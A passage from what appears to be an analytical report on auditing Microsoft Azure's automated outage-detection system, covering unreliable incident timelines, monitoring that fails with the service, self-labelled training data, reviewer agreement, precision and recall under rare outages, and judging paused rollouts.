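| 19:41 | All affected Azure services have recovered. | Barua, from Microsoft's review |

The first user report came 22 minutes after the outage began and the last came 35 minutes before the network was working again, so user reports would have made the outage look shorter than it was. People stop reporting a fault once they know that everyone has it. MongoDB's notice came 97 minutes after the start, and 16 of the 19 other companies' services that Barua tracked still had open incidents after Azure had recovered. Those notices show that the outage affected other companies, but they are poor evidence of when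 it started or ended.

Trackers that copy status pages made larger errors. The outage lasted four hours and 57 minutes, but Pingoru lists it as a major incident lasting 46 minutes, and IsDown's *Active* (2026) lists it as a minor one lasting 44. Both sites were following a notice that Microsoft probably replaced with a differently titled one while the outage continued. An auditor who relied on either site would have wrongly concluded that a correct five-hour declaration overstated the outage by more than four hours.

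Even Microsoft gave two start times, four minutes apart. Its closing notice, which Alkira's *Networking issues impacting Azure Services in West US* (2026) reproduces, says 14:40. Four minutes is unimportant in a five-hour outage but could decide whether a declaration met a five-minute deadline.

### When monitoring fails along with the service

Microsoft's list of services affected on 23 July included Azure Monitor, Application Insights and Log Analytics, which collect measurements and logs for customers, and Microsoft Sentinel, which looks for security threats. flyingpenguin concludes that, for both Microsoft and its customers, "the tools that observe the network went down with the network".

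The list supports this for customers, but it is weaker evidence about Microsoft, which may watch its network with other tools. According to the review that Surfing Complexity quotes, Microsoft's automated recovery system detected the device failures and tried several times to restore the devices, but it failed because it needed the connection that the outage had cut.

Monitoring data has also disappeared or arrived late in other incidents. When a West US datacenter lost power on 7 February 2026, Microsoft warned that Azure Monitor customers might have seen "temporary alerting gaps", and that Application Insights data might have been late or incomplete for more than 20 hours. On 29 May, a thunderstorm led to cooling failures in another region, West US 2. Microsoft records that every other affected service had recovered by 20:18, but Log Analytics and Application Insights took until 02:30 the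 next morning. They depended on the storage systems that came back last, and then had to process a backlog of data.

An auditor can easily mistake a gap in telemetry for a quiet period. If failed requests never reach the log, the log shows few failures. The auditor should therefore count how many measurements arrived in each minute, compare that with the usual number, and mark periods with unusually few as unknown. Data copied before delayed measurements arrive will also be incomplete, so it is worth copying the data again a few days later.

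An outage can also disrupt the channels through which customers learn about it. After the faulty configuration change of October 2025, Microsoft had to move the Azure Portal, the website where customers manage their services, off the failing content delivery network so that administrators could get back in, according to InfoQ (2025). On 23 July Microsoft directed users of its office software to an online admin centre for details of the incident, but 6 per cent of the Downdetector complaints were about the admin centre itself, as Geo News reported. Neither account shows that Microsoft's public status page went down, but they do show that an auditor should not plan to collect evidence through the provider's own portal during an outage.

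To guard against shared failures, the auditor can list what each source needs to work, including its region, network route, login system and storage. If the component that failed is on a source's list, the auditor can't infer anything from a lack of reports from that source during the outage.

### Health checks that were wrong in both directions

Many automated decisions depend on a health check, a small test that software runs to decide whether one copy of a service (an instance) is fit to use. Two Azure incidents on consecutive days in September 2026 show that such checks can reject instances that should have stayed in service and pass others that were not ready. Microsoft published detailed reviews of both incidents but did not say in either whether Brain was involved.

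On 29 September, Azure's OpenAI service and related AI products failed intermittently in the Sweden Central region for almost six hours. A planned deployment of an internal service had emptied its caches, which store recently used information, at a busy time. Two defects also caused most lookups to bypass the caches. The internal service began sending about 20 times the normal traffic to a backend service, which needed a database to answer.

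The machines running the backend service ran out of network connections, so its instances could not open new ones to the database, which was healthy throughout. The health check required each instance to reach the database, and every instance that failed the check restarted automatically. This left fewer instances to handle the load, and more of them failed.

| Time (UTC), 29 September | What happened |
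|---|---|
| 09:38 | The deployment begins and empties the caches. |
| 10:00 | Traffic to the backend service rises sharply. |
| 10:03 | Customers' requests begin to fail. |
| 10:17 | Monitoring detects the failures and alerts engineers. |
| 10:28 | Engineers are investigating. |
| 11:21 | More teams join and review recent deployments of the OpenAI service. |
| 11:30 | Engineers find that connections to the cache and database are timing out. |
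| 13:55 | They confirm that the database is healthy and try changing the number of instances. |
| 15:00 | They add computing resources and restart some instances. |
| 15:40 | They remove the database connection from the health check, and recovery begins. |
| 15:58 | The service has recovered. |
| 16:30 | Engineers trace the extra traffic to the deployment. |

The health check correctly detected a problem, since an instance without a database connection cannot do all of its work. But it wrongly attributed the problem to the instance, the kind of fault a restart can fix. An auditor who counted restarts as confirmed instance failures would have recorded many faults that did not exist. The database's records, together with a connection test from a machine outside the overloaded group, would have shown where the problem was.

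The review also shows why ground truth about causes has to be established after the incident. Engineers checked the OpenAI service's recent deployments at 11:21, but the deployment responsible was an internal service's. They linked it to the incident more than five hours later, after customers had recovered.

The next day's error was in the opposite direction. Azure had paused operating-system updates for a group of network gateways. When the pause expired, many updates resumed within a short time. The restarting gateways flooded a regional control service with requests for their configuration, which an earlier software change had made slower to process.

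Some of these gateways belonged to ExpressRoute, which links customers' own networks to Azure. Each gateway has redundant instances, and the update is supposed to restart an instance only when another is ready to carry the traffic. After the first instance restarted, Azure marked it healthy before it had recovered its configuration and routes. The update moved on to the other instance, and some customers lost their connection because neither instance had the routes it needed.

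| Time (UTC), 30 September to 1 October | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20:30 | Management operations begin to fail for several networking services. |
| 20:43 | Monitoring detects poor ExpressRoute connectivity. |
| 20:58 | Monitoring detects failures of the control service in more regions. |
| 21:12 | Several teams are investigating. |
| 21:45 | Microsoft pauses further gateway updates. |
| 22:09 | Moving traffic elsewhere brings only temporary relief, and engineers stop doing it. |
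| 22:15 | Engineers look into problems with adding capacity. |
| 22:36 | Affected ExpressRoute gateways reconnect using their last working configurations. |
| 23:55 | Engineers link the slow processing to the earlier software change. |
| 01:15 | They begin to reverse that change, starting with one region. |
| 02:15 | They finish, and the incident ends. |

Separate monitoring detected the ExpressRoute problem 13 minutes after the incident began, so Azure was recording a connectivity failure while individual instances were marked healthy. To find out which was right, an auditor would have to send traffic through a gateway and check whether it reached the network at the other end. A probe that only checked whether the instance had started would also have wrongly reported it as healthy.

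Both incidents are also good models for injected faults. Engineers could cut a group of test instances off from a working database, or delay a test gateway's routes after a restart, and check whether the monitoring system identifies the right component.

### When the system writes its own answer key

Providers have large collections of labelled incidents in their ticketing systems, but these can be unreliable for scoring a monitoring system because the system may have written some of the labels. Suppose it declares an outage and names a rollout as the cause. A busy engineer fixes the problem and closes the ticket without changing that explanation. The ticket joins the incident history, which the system consults when a similar pattern appears and developers use to train the next version. Anyone who later scores the system against this history will be treating its original guess as the correct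 answer.

The history also omits outages that neither the system nor anyone else recorded. The earlier example of 10,000 checks shows how much these gaps can raise the scores. Suppose engineers corrected only three of the system's eight false alarms, and only four of its ten missed outages received a ticket.

| | True result | Result from the incident history |
|---|---|---|
| **Outages counted** | 50 | 49 |
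| **Declarations counted as right** | 40 of 48 | 45 of 48 |
| **Precision** | 83% | 94% |
| **Recall** | 80% | 92% |

The total number of outages is almost correct, so nothing looks wrong. An auditor needs evidence from outside the history to find the six unrecorded outages, or at least to estimate their number.

Microsoft's research used incident records both to train language models and to test them. In *Towards Highly Reliable Services with AIOps*, Wang, Bansal and colleagues studied more than 40,000 incidents from Microsoft's cloud services. They gave language models the title and summary of each incident, asked for a root cause, and measured how closely the wording resembled the cause recorded in the company's incident-management portal. Fine-tuning a GPT-3.5 model on incident data raised its average similarity score for root causes by 45.5 per cent.

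Measuring models against what engineers wrote is reasonable if the engineers investigated. But models score higher the more closely their answers resemble the record, and a model trained on similar records will learn the patterns in them, including any habitual misdiagnosis. If models later fill in the root-cause field themselves, the test becomes circular. The models also did better on incidents reported by machines than on those reported by customers, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the repetitiveness of machine reports. A test made up mostly of machine-reported incidents would therefore overstate such a model's overall performance.

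Brain's published precision and recall also depend on where the labels came from, but Chen does not describe the labels used. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the figures measure how often Brain was right or how often engineers left its conclusions unchanged.

Each label should include who assigned it and on what evidence, so that an auditor can distinguish causes that engineers established from those they merely accepted. The provider should also set aside independently judged cases, keeping them out of the training data and the history that the system consults.

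### Judging cases without the system's explanation

People still have to decide what the evidence shows, and slow responses in one region with a few complaints may be hard to classify. Before looking at any cases, the auditor writes a standard that defines an outage and sets rules for evidence. For example, it might count an outage when probes on two separate networks, or the logs of three unrelated customers, show more than 1 per cent of requests in a region failing for at least five minutes. It should also cover missing data, conflicting sources, and how to set the start and end times.

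Two reviewers then judge each case separately. They receive the probe results, customers' logs and early support tickets, with the system's determination removed. They should not see the incident title or the customer notice either, since both may repeat the system's explanation. They may read the post-incident review after recording a first judgement, and should record any change of mind and the reason for it. The cases must include both periods when the system declared an outage and periods when it did not, or reviewers could infer its decision from receiving the case. Engineers who handled the incident can answer factual questions, but should not serve as reviewers because they already know the system's explanation.

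Each reviewer chooses "outage", "no outage" or "undetermined". The last option is for cases where the evidence is missing or conflicting. Without it, reviewers would have to guess, and nobody could later tell the guesses from the findings. A third reviewer settles disagreements, but the auditor keeps the original judgements because they show how well the standard works.

The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two people will sometimes agree by chance. Here are invented results for 100 cases:

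| | B: outage | B: no outage | B: undetermined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: outage** | 30 | 5 | 3 | 38 |
| **A: no outage** | 4 | 44 | 2 | 50 |
| **A: undetermined** | 2 | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| **Total** | 36 | 52 | 12 | 100 |

The reviewers gave the same answer in 30 + 44 + 7 = 81 cases, so the observed agreement is 0.81. To find the agreement expected by chance, multiply the two reviewers' shares for each answer and add the results: 0.38 × 0.36 + 0.50 × 0.52 + 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.41. Then:

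kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.81 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41) = 0.68

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A value of 0.68 is respectable, but the nine cases in which only one reviewer found an outage are worth examining. If most of them involve slow responses, for example, the standard probably needs a clearer rule for when slowness counts as an outage.

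Percentage agreement, like accuracy, can mislead when outages are rare. Suppose two reviewers examine 1,000 ordinary periods. They agree on two outages, each finds four more that the other rejects, and they agree that nothing happened in the other 990 periods. They agree on 99.2 per cent of the periods, but kappa is only 0.33 because they agree on just two of the ten outages that either of them found. The auditor should publish the full table of agreements and disagreements along with kappa.

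The final scores should show undecided cases. If reviewers confirm 37 of 48 declarations, reject 5 and cannot decide on 6, precision is between 77 per cent (37 of 48) and 90 per cent (43 of 48). Leaving out the undecided cases would give a single figure of 88 per cent (37 of 42) and hide the uncertainty.

High agreement shows that the reviewers applied the standard consistently, but it does not prove that they are right. Two careful people who received only the link status from 23 July would both have concluded that the network was healthy. The evidence reviewers receive therefore still has to come from independent sources.

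### How an explanation can sway reviewers

Reviewers work without the system's explanation to avoid automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and give too little weight to evidence against it. A fluent explanation may strengthen this tendency. A reviewer who has read that a rollout caused an outage knows which chart to open first and will probably find something there consistent with that explanation.

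During the July outage, Microsoft's engineers suspected physical work early enough to stop it throughout the region, but their instruments showed a healthy physical layer and they could not connect the work to the outage. This is weak evidence of bias, because relying on those readings was reasonable given what they knew. But it shows how a wrong reading from a machine can lead competent people away from a correct suspicion.

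Asking engineers whether explanations are useful does not measure what effect the explanations have. Wang and colleagues asked the engineers responsible for incidents to rate the models' suggestions, and more than 70 per cent gave them at least three out of five for usefulness. But an engineer could rate a persuasive wrong answer as highly as a correct one, particularly if the engineer has not yet established the cause.

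An auditor can measure how the monitoring system's explanations affect reviewers by injecting faults, so that the true cause is known. Suppose the auditor takes 40 cases in which the system named the wrong cause and asks reviewers to name the cause in each, showing them the system's explanation in 20 cases chosen at random. If they choose the system's wrong answer in 4 of the 20 cases without the explanation and in 11 of the 20 with it, the explanation has raised the rate of that error from 20 per cent to 55 per cent. The auditor should also mix in cases in which the system was right. Otherwise reviewers would soon learn to reject whatever the system suggested, and the auditor could not tell whether good explanations help them find the cause.

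## Scoring outage declarations: false alarms, misses and delays

Once reviewers have labelled each case, an auditor can count the correct declarations, false alarms and missed outages. The scores calculated from these counts depend heavily on which cases the auditor includes and how many there are. Microsoft's published recall figures range from 4 to 98 per cent.

### Microsoft's published figures

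Chen's slides, from a spring 2024 course, list Brain's detection precision as 98.83 per cent and its recall as 98.26 per cent. *Markov Model for Improved Outage Candidate Generation in Supervised Outage Prediction Models*, a short 2026 workshop paper by Mate, Wu and other Microsoft staff, tested two ways of declaring outages. On Azure's OpenAI service, the better one had a precision of 72.7 per cent and a recall of 15.1 per cent.

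The two sets of figures probably describe different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't necessarily mean that Brain had become much worse. Chen's figures are for "detection", and the slides define an incident as any interruption or degradation of a component, and an outage as a severe incident with widespread impact. If Chen was counting incidents, most of Brain's score came from small, routine faults.

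A high detection rate can hide missed critical incidents. *Towards Intelligent Incident Management* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2020) reported that Microsoft could alert engineers to 97 per cent of incidents automatically. Critical incidents made up less than 0.5 per cent of the total in each of the six core services studied, and Microsoft often failed to detect them immediately. If five out of 1,000 incidents were critical, a system could miss all five and still catch 97 per cent of the total.

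The services differ too. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, compared Microsoft's generative AI services, including Azure OpenAI, with its other cloud services. People, rather than monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents in the AI services and 13.7 per cent elsewhere. Of the incidents that monitors reported, 11.0 per cent were false alarms in the AI services and 3.8 per cent elsewhere. Engineers had adapted many of the AI services' monitors from other kinds of service, and it was often users who noticed when a model returned nonsense without an error. Azure OpenAI is therefore a hard test, and the services behind Brain's score, which Chen does not list, may have been easier.

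Mate and colleagues do not mention Brain, so the model they tested may or may not be part of it. Neither source reports the test period, who labelled the cases, or how the scorers matched declarations to real events. Chen also omits the counts. Although Chen's percentages are given to two decimal places, they could come from a test as small as 169 hits, 2 false alarms and 3 misses.

An older figure for Brain is just as hard to interpret. *AIOps Innovations of Incident Management for Cloud Services* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2020) reported an F1 of 0.89 for predicting outages from 8,000 incidents, collected over a year in tens of datacenters. A system could get that score by having 89 per cent precision and recall, or by raising no false alarms but missing a fifth of all outages.

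In July 2026, Microsoft wrote that Brain's "coverage of in-scope incidents continues to expand". An auditor should ask how Microsoft decides what is in scope. If Microsoft excludes services that Brain does not yet watch, customers could lose one of them and the outage would not count as a miss.

### A rule that remembers the last hour

Mate and colleagues started with a model that estimates, at each moment, the probability that a service is having an outage. Systems usually declare an outage when this probability, or its recent average, crosses a fixed limit. A brief spike can cause a false alarm, while a probability that stays moderately high for hours may never reach the limit.

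Their alternative describes the recent path of the probability as well as its current value. It works in four steps:

1. Record the current probability, its recent history, whether it is rising, falling or stable, and how much it has changed over periods such as the last 30 and 60 minutes.
2. Treat each combination of these as a state.
3. Use past data to find how often there was an outage when the service was in that state.
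4. Declare an outage when the service enters a state for which that share is above a limit, which is also learned from past data.

Suppose a service has spent 400 moments in the state "above 0.8 after a sharp rise", 40 of them (10 per cent) during outages, and 200 moments in the state "around 0.5 and stable for an hour", 90 of them (45 per cent) during outages. With a limit of 40 per cent, the rule would declare an outage in the stable state but not in the spike, even though the model's probability is higher there.

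Describing the path in detail creates many states, and outages are rare, so some states will have very few past examples. A state that occurred twice, once during an outage, has an outage share of 50 per cent, but an estimate from two examples is little better than a guess. The paper does not give the number of states or explain how the rule handles rare ones.

### Eight outages out of 53

The paper gives counts for Azure OpenAI. For Azure Databricks, a data-analysis service, it gives percentages and the number of false alarms, which are enough to calculate the other counts. The baseline uses the model's probability directly. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent Wilson intervals, calculated here from the counts.

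| | OpenAI, baseline | OpenAI, state-based rule | Databricks, baseline | Databricks, state-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outages caught** | 4 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| **False alarms** | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **Outages missed** | 49 | 45 | 42 | 43 |
| **Precision** | 66.7% (30–90%) | 72.7% (43–90%) | 50.0% (19–81%) | 66.7% (21–94%) |
| **Recall** | 7.5% (3–18%) | 15.1% (8–27%) | 6.7% (2–18%) | 4.4% (1–15%) |
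| **F1** | 0.136 | 0.250 | 0.118 | 0.083 |

Mate and colleagues claim "fewer false positives (3 vs. 2)" for Azure OpenAI, but by their own counts the rule raised one more. Precision still rose because correct declarations doubled. On Databricks, the rule raised fewer false alarms but caught one fewer outage. The paper does not give an F1 for Databricks, but its counts imply that F1 fell.

A Wilson interval shows which true rates are reasonably compatible with a small sample. If p is the observed share, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, the interval is:

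(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For the state-based rule on Azure OpenAI, precision has p = 8/11 and n = 11, which gives a Wilson interval of 43 to 90 per cent. Recall has p = 8/53 and n = 53, which gives 8 to 27 per cent. A simpler formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), fails when p is at or near 0 or 1. If all 11 declarations had been right, it would give 100 to 100 per cent, even though 11 cases can't prove that the system never raises a false alarm. The Wilson interval would be 74 to 100 per cent.

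The precision figures for Azure OpenAI are thus compatible with an improvement, no change or a decline. The evidence on recall is slightly better, because both methods were tested on the same 53 outages. At best, the new rule caught all four outages that the baseline caught, plus four more. If the two methods were equally good, and chance decided which of them caught each of those additional four, one or the other would catch all four one time in eight. If the new rule missed some of the outages the baseline caught, the evidence is even weaker. The paper calls its results initial, and the rule seems worth testing on more outages.

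Recall is clearly low, however. Even the top of the interval is 27 per cent, so the rule missed most outages in these cases. All these intervals assume that the cases are independent. If one regional failure produced five of the eight hits, the test provides less information than eight independent hits would. The paper is also unclear about whether it counted whole outages or separate moments within them.

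### When outages are rare

Chen's ratio of 1 abnormal case to 10,000 normal ones makes high precision very difficult. At that ratio, there are 100 outages for every million normal cases. If a system catches 98 of those outages, its precision depends on its false-alarm rate, which here means the share of normal cases in which it declares an outage.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
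| **1%** | 10,000 | 1% |
| **0.1%** | 1,000 | 9% |
| **0.01%** | 100 | 49% |
| **0.001%** | 10 | 91% |
| **0.0001%** | 1 | 99% |

A system that raises false alarms on 1 per cent of normal cases would therefore be wrong in 99 of every 100 declarations. To reach Chen's 98.83 per cent, Brain could raise only about 1.2 false alarms per million normal cases.

Some authors use "false-alarm rate" to mean the share of alarms that were false. Chen, Yan and colleagues reported a rate of 11.0 per cent in this sense, which corresponds to a precision of 89 per cent. If the system had instead raised alarms in 11.0 per cent of normal cases, almost nobody could use it.

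The mix of cases in a test can cause the same confusion. Suppose developers test a system on 10,000 outages and 10,000 normal cases. It catches 9,826 of the outages and raises 116 false alarms, so its precision is 98.83 per cent and its recall 98.26 per cent, as in the slides. In production, with 10,000 normal cases for every outage, the same system would have a precision below 1 per cent. Chen does not describe the mix behind Brain's scores. An auditor should calculate precision from cases in the proportions found in production, or correct for the difference.

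Researchers who simulate detectors have to make a similar choice. *Modeling Anomaly Detection in Cloud Services* (2025) compares how detectors with different precision and recall affect a service's performance and cost, assuming that 4 per cent of cases are anomalies. At that rate, a detector with 98 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate has a precision of 80 per cent, compared with 1 per cent at Chen's ratio.

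The number of false alarms also depends on how much each case covers. According to Xu, Azure monitors 286 million resources a minute. If Brain judged each one separately every minute, 1.2 false alarms per million would mean more than 300 false alarms a minute, which no team could tolerate. Brain presumably groups the evidence before anything reaches an engineer. A provider should publish the number of false alarms per service per month alongside precision, because that number determines how often false alarms affect engineers and customers.

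### Looking for outages that nobody declared

Precision is easier to check than recall because the auditor can review every declaration. To measure recall, the auditor has to find outages among a vast number of periods in which the system declared nothing.

Auditors can check for missed outages by reviewing a random sample of the hours in which the system declared nothing. Suppose there are 100,000 such service-hours (one service running for one hour), and reviewers examine 1,000 of them and find no outage. The number of missed hours may still be well above zero. If a share p of the hours contained an outage, the chance of finding none in 1,000 would be (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.3 per cent. The rule of three gives this upper 95 per cent limit as about 3/n after n cases with no events. Here the limit is 0.3 per cent of 100,000, or about 300 missed hours.

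That leaves recall almost unknown. If the system had correctly declared 60 hours of outage, its recall by hours could be anywhere from 17 per cent (60 of 360) to 100 per cent. To bring the upper limit down to 10 missed hours, reviewers would have to examine about 26,000 hours and find no missed outages.

Stratified sampling makes better use of the same effort. The auditor groups the hours by how suspicious they look, examines a larger share of the suspicious ones, and weights the results by group size. Suspicious hours might include those with failed outside probes, unusually many support tickets, missing telemetry, or a system score just below the threshold for declaring an outage.

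Microsoft Research's *Intelligent monitoring* (2024) studied a year of incidents at Microsoft. It found that 27.25 per cent of the incidents that monitoring failed to detect led to outages, and that missing monitors and alerts accounted for more than 40 per cent of these detection failures. Services with few monitors, or with new features that are not yet monitored, should therefore also make up a larger share of the sample.

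Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 hours look suspicious. Reviewers examine 500 of them and 500 of the other 98,000.

| | Suspicious hours | Other hours |
|---|---|---|
| **Total** | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| **Examined** | 500 | 500 |
| **Outages found** | 20 | 0 |
| **Estimated missed hours** | 80 | 0 |
| **95% range** | About 50 to 120 | 0 to about 590 |

A simple random sample of 1,000 hours would have included only about 20 suspicious ones and probably found one missed outage or none. The stratified sample shows that the system missed at least about 50 outage hours, so its recall by hours is at most about 55 per cent. The sample gives a weaker lower limit on recall because reviewers examined fewer of the ordinary hours. Concentrating on suspicious hours is a good way to catch an exaggerated claim of high recall, but confirming that recall is high also requires a large sample of ordinary hours.

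Estimating total outages from a sample requires weighting the results by each group's share of all hours. Twenty outages in 1,000 reviewed hours cannot simply be scaled up to 2,000 in the full 100,000, because half of the reviewed hours came from a group that makes up only 2 per cent of the total.

### Estimating the total from two incomplete lists

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method, capture-recapture, also works with two lists of outages. Suppose the system found 40 confirmed outages, support tickets revealed 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The system caught 24 of the 30 outages known from tickets, or 80 per cent. If it caught the same share of all outages, its 40 are 80 per cent of the total:

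total = (40 × 30) / 24 = 50

The two lists contain 46 different outages, and about four more probably appear on neither, for an estimated total of 50. The system declared 40 of these, so its estimated recall is 80 per cent. Allowing for random variation alone, the total could be anywhere from 46 to roughly 55.

The calculation assumes that being on one list does not make an outage more likely to be on the other. This is unlikely to be true for Brain, because a rise in support tickets can help to cause a declaration, and customers who receive an outage notice may then open a ticket. Both effects increase the overlap, which makes the estimated total too small because the calculation divides by the overlap. With 70 real outages and independent lists, the expected overlap would be only 17. If the links between the lists raised it to 24, the auditor would still estimate a total of 50 and report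 a recall of 80 per cent, when the true figure was 57 per cent.

Size has the same effect even if neither list influences the other. A large outage is easy for both the system and customers to notice, and a small one is easy for both to miss. Dividing the outages by size before doing the calculation reduces this bias:

| | Found by system | Found by tickets | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
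| **Large outages** | 28 | 24 | 22 | 31 |
| **Small outages** | 12 | 6 | 2 | 36 |
| **Sum of the two groups** | 40 | 30 | 24 | 67 |
| **Calculated without dividing** | 40 | 30 | 24 | 50 |

The counts are the same as before, but the estimated total rises from 50 to 67 and the system's recall falls from 80 to 60 per cent. The estimate for small outages is fragile because it depends on two shared outages. A third would lower it from 36 to 24.

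A list of outages from outside probes would be more independent of Brain than one from tickets. But two lists cannot account for outages that neither source could detect, such as a fault in a function that no probe tests and no customer has yet used. When the lists overlap more than independent lists would, as they usually will, the auditor should present the estimated total as a minimum and the estimated recall as a maximum.

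### Delay, including the outages never caught

A correct declaration can still come too late to help. *Towards Intelligent Incident Management* defines Microsoft's time to detect as the time from the start of an incident's impact, when the service falls below its promised level, until the incident is detected. This excludes any earlier slow decline, so the choice of starting point can make a system look faster.

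Delays and misses often have the same origin. Chen, Yan and colleagues describe a Microsoft monitor that raises an incident if more than 4 per cent of calls have failed over the past 60 minutes. With steady traffic and no earlier failures, its delay depends on how bad the problem is:

| Calls failing | Time until the monitor raises an incident |
|---|---|
| **100%** | 2.4 minutes |
| **10%** | 24 minutes |
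| **5%** | 48 minutes |
| **4% or fewer** | Never |

If 10 per cent of calls fail for 20 minutes and the service then recovers, the monitor misses the incident. A shorter window or a lower limit would catch it, but according to the study, either change could also cause more false alarms.

Providers often summarise delay as an average over the outages they detected. This leaves out the worst cases, since an outage that the system never caught has no delay to average. Suppose a system faces 50 outages and catches 40:

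| Time since the outage began | Outages declared so far | Share of the 40 caught | Share of all 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5 minutes** | 15 | 38% | 30% |
| **10 minutes** | 25 | 63% | 50% |
| **30 minutes** | 35 | 88% | 70% |
| **60 minutes** | 38 | 95% | 76% |
| **Ever** | 40 | 100% | 80% |

A provider could truthfully claim that the system declares 95 per cent of detected outages within an hour. But a customer who wants to know the chance that an outage will be declared within an hour needs the figure in the last column, 76 per cent. If an update made the system miss the five outages it used to declare after more than 30 minutes, the average delay would fall, but the last column would show that the system had become worse.

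The auditor should publish the share of all outages, including missed ones, that the system declared within each of several time limits. The auditor should also check early declarations separately for false alarms, because a system can declare faster by accepting weaker evidence. The balance between misses and false alarms can change during an outage. *ActionNex* (2026), which tests a system that recommends actions to engineers, found that recall rose and precision fell as outages progressed. Declarations may follow a different pattern from recommendations, but a single score for the whole outage would hide either pattern.

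Published delays are too few to show how quickly Azure normally detects outages. ITPro reports that Microsoft noticed the October 2025 outage within 20 minutes, but such figures cover only outages that were detected and became public. Xu claims a 68 per cent reduction in "time to outage", presumably the time it takes to declare one, but the slides include neither the original time nor how missed outages were treated. Mate and colleagues report no delays, which is an important gap in a test of their rule because a state such as "moderately high for an hour" takes at least an hour to arise.

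### Choosing a limit by what mistakes cost

A system that estimates the probability of an outage needs a threshold above which it declares one. F1 is a poor way to choose that threshold because it doesn't account for how much harm false alarms and misses do.

If p is the probability of an outage, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, then staying silent costs p × M on average and declaring costs (1 − p) × F. Declaring is cheaper when:

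p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the system should declare an outage whenever it puts the probability of one above 10 per cent. The threshold rises to 50 per cent if the two are equally harmful, and to 80 per cent if a false alarm is four times as harmful as a miss. The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate, so the auditor should check that outages occur in about 10 per cent of the cases to which the system assigns a probability of 10 per cent.

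Chen's slides cite a 2016 estimate that an outage costs $17,000 a minute. If a declaration shortened an outage by 20 minutes, missing it would cost $340,000. Suppose a false alarm costs $10,000 in engineers' time. Declaring would then be worthwhile even at a 3 per cent chance of an outage, so the system would be right to declare in many cases where there was probably none. Engineers would soon ignore such a system. Xu's observation that they do not accept a single false alarm suggests that the $10,000 figure leaves out lost trust, which is harder to price and grows with each mistake.

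An auditor can compare two settings without knowing the exact costs. Here the cautious setting has the counts from the earlier example of 10,000 checks, and the sensitive one is invented:

| | Cautious setting | Sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| **Outages caught** | 40 | 46 |
| **False alarms** | 8 | 40 |
| **Outages missed** | 10 | 4 |
| **F1** | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| **Cost if a miss equals 2 false alarms** | 28 | 48 |
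| **Cost if a miss equals 10 false alarms** | 108 | 80 |

The sensitive setting catches six more outages but raises 32 more false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 5.3 times as harmful as a false alarm. The cautious setting has the higher F1 score regardless of how harmful each type of error is.

The same method helps interpret the mixed results of the state-based rule. On Azure OpenAI, the rule caught four more outages but raised one more false alarm, so it did better unless a false alarm is more than four times as bad as a miss. On Databricks, it raised two fewer false alarms but missed one more outage, so it did better only if a miss is less than twice as bad as a false alarm. The rule therefore did better on both services if a false alarm is between half and four times as bad as a miss, although the counts are small enough that a few different outages could reverse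 this.

One probability threshold is unlikely to suit every action that follows from a determination. Asking an engineer to look at a chart takes little time, so a low probability can justify it. Telling thousands of customers that Azure has failed can do more harm if it is wrong, so it needs stronger evidence. The four outputs that Microsoft lists for Brain do not include a probability. If the software that acts on a determination receives only those outputs, it cannot apply its own threshold, and an auditor should ask how Microsoft accounts for the different consequences of a false alarm.

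Changing the limit can help a system detect only the outages for which it had some evidence, not those in which it received no measurements of the part that failed. In Microsoft Research's study, about 13 per cent of the incidents that monitoring failed to detect involved alerting logic that engineers needed to revise. Three times as many went undetected because monitors and alerts were missing, and the next most common problem was a missing or unsuitable signal.

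## Judging paused rollouts when the harm never happened

When a system declares an outage, an auditor can check whether the service was down. A pause is harder to judge because it changes what happens next. If the system stops a rollout after two regions and the third stays healthy, the auditor can't tell from the third region's records whether the pause prevented an outage or the rollout was harmless.

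In its example of a bad rollout, Microsoft writes that after Brain pauses the rollout, the next customers "aren't impacted at all". That is a claim about what would have happened without the pause. Microsoft does not say in the post how many rollouts Brain has paused or how many of those pauses prevented harm.

Researchers call this a selective labels problem, meaning that a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases them. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same difficulty in lending, where repayment records showed which approved borrowers had defaulted but not whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

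Rollouts that the system lets through resemble approved loans. If one causes an outage, engineers will usually find out, so an auditor can count many of the misses. Paused rollouts resemble rejected applications, and an auditor can't easily tell which pauses were false alarms. Precision is therefore harder to check than recall for pauses, although it was easier to check for outage declarations. Recall is uncertain too, because calculating it requires the number of paused rollouts that would have caused harm.

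The auditor does have one advantage over the lender, whose rejected applicants receive no money at all. A paused rollout has usually reached some machines already, and what happened on them is evidence about the rest.

### From a fault to a no-go decision

The most detailed public account of automated pauses at Microsoft concerns an older system, Gandalf. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Gandalf*, described it after more than 18 months in production. Azure had more than 300 rollouts a day, and about 45 per cent of its clusters (groups of machines) received several in one day. When machines began to fail, Gandalf had to work out which rollout was responsible, if any. It did so in five steps:

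1. Find unusual faults. Gandalf grouped similar error messages into fault signatures and used the past 30 days to forecast how often each should occur. A count more than four standard deviations from the forecast was an anomaly.
2. Compare times. Each fault counted as a vote against every component updated on the same machine shortly before it, and as a veto in favour of any component updated shortly after it.
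3. Compare places. Gandalf calculated what share of the machines with the fault had developed it during a component's rollout. If the share was below 80 per cent, it dropped that component as a suspect.
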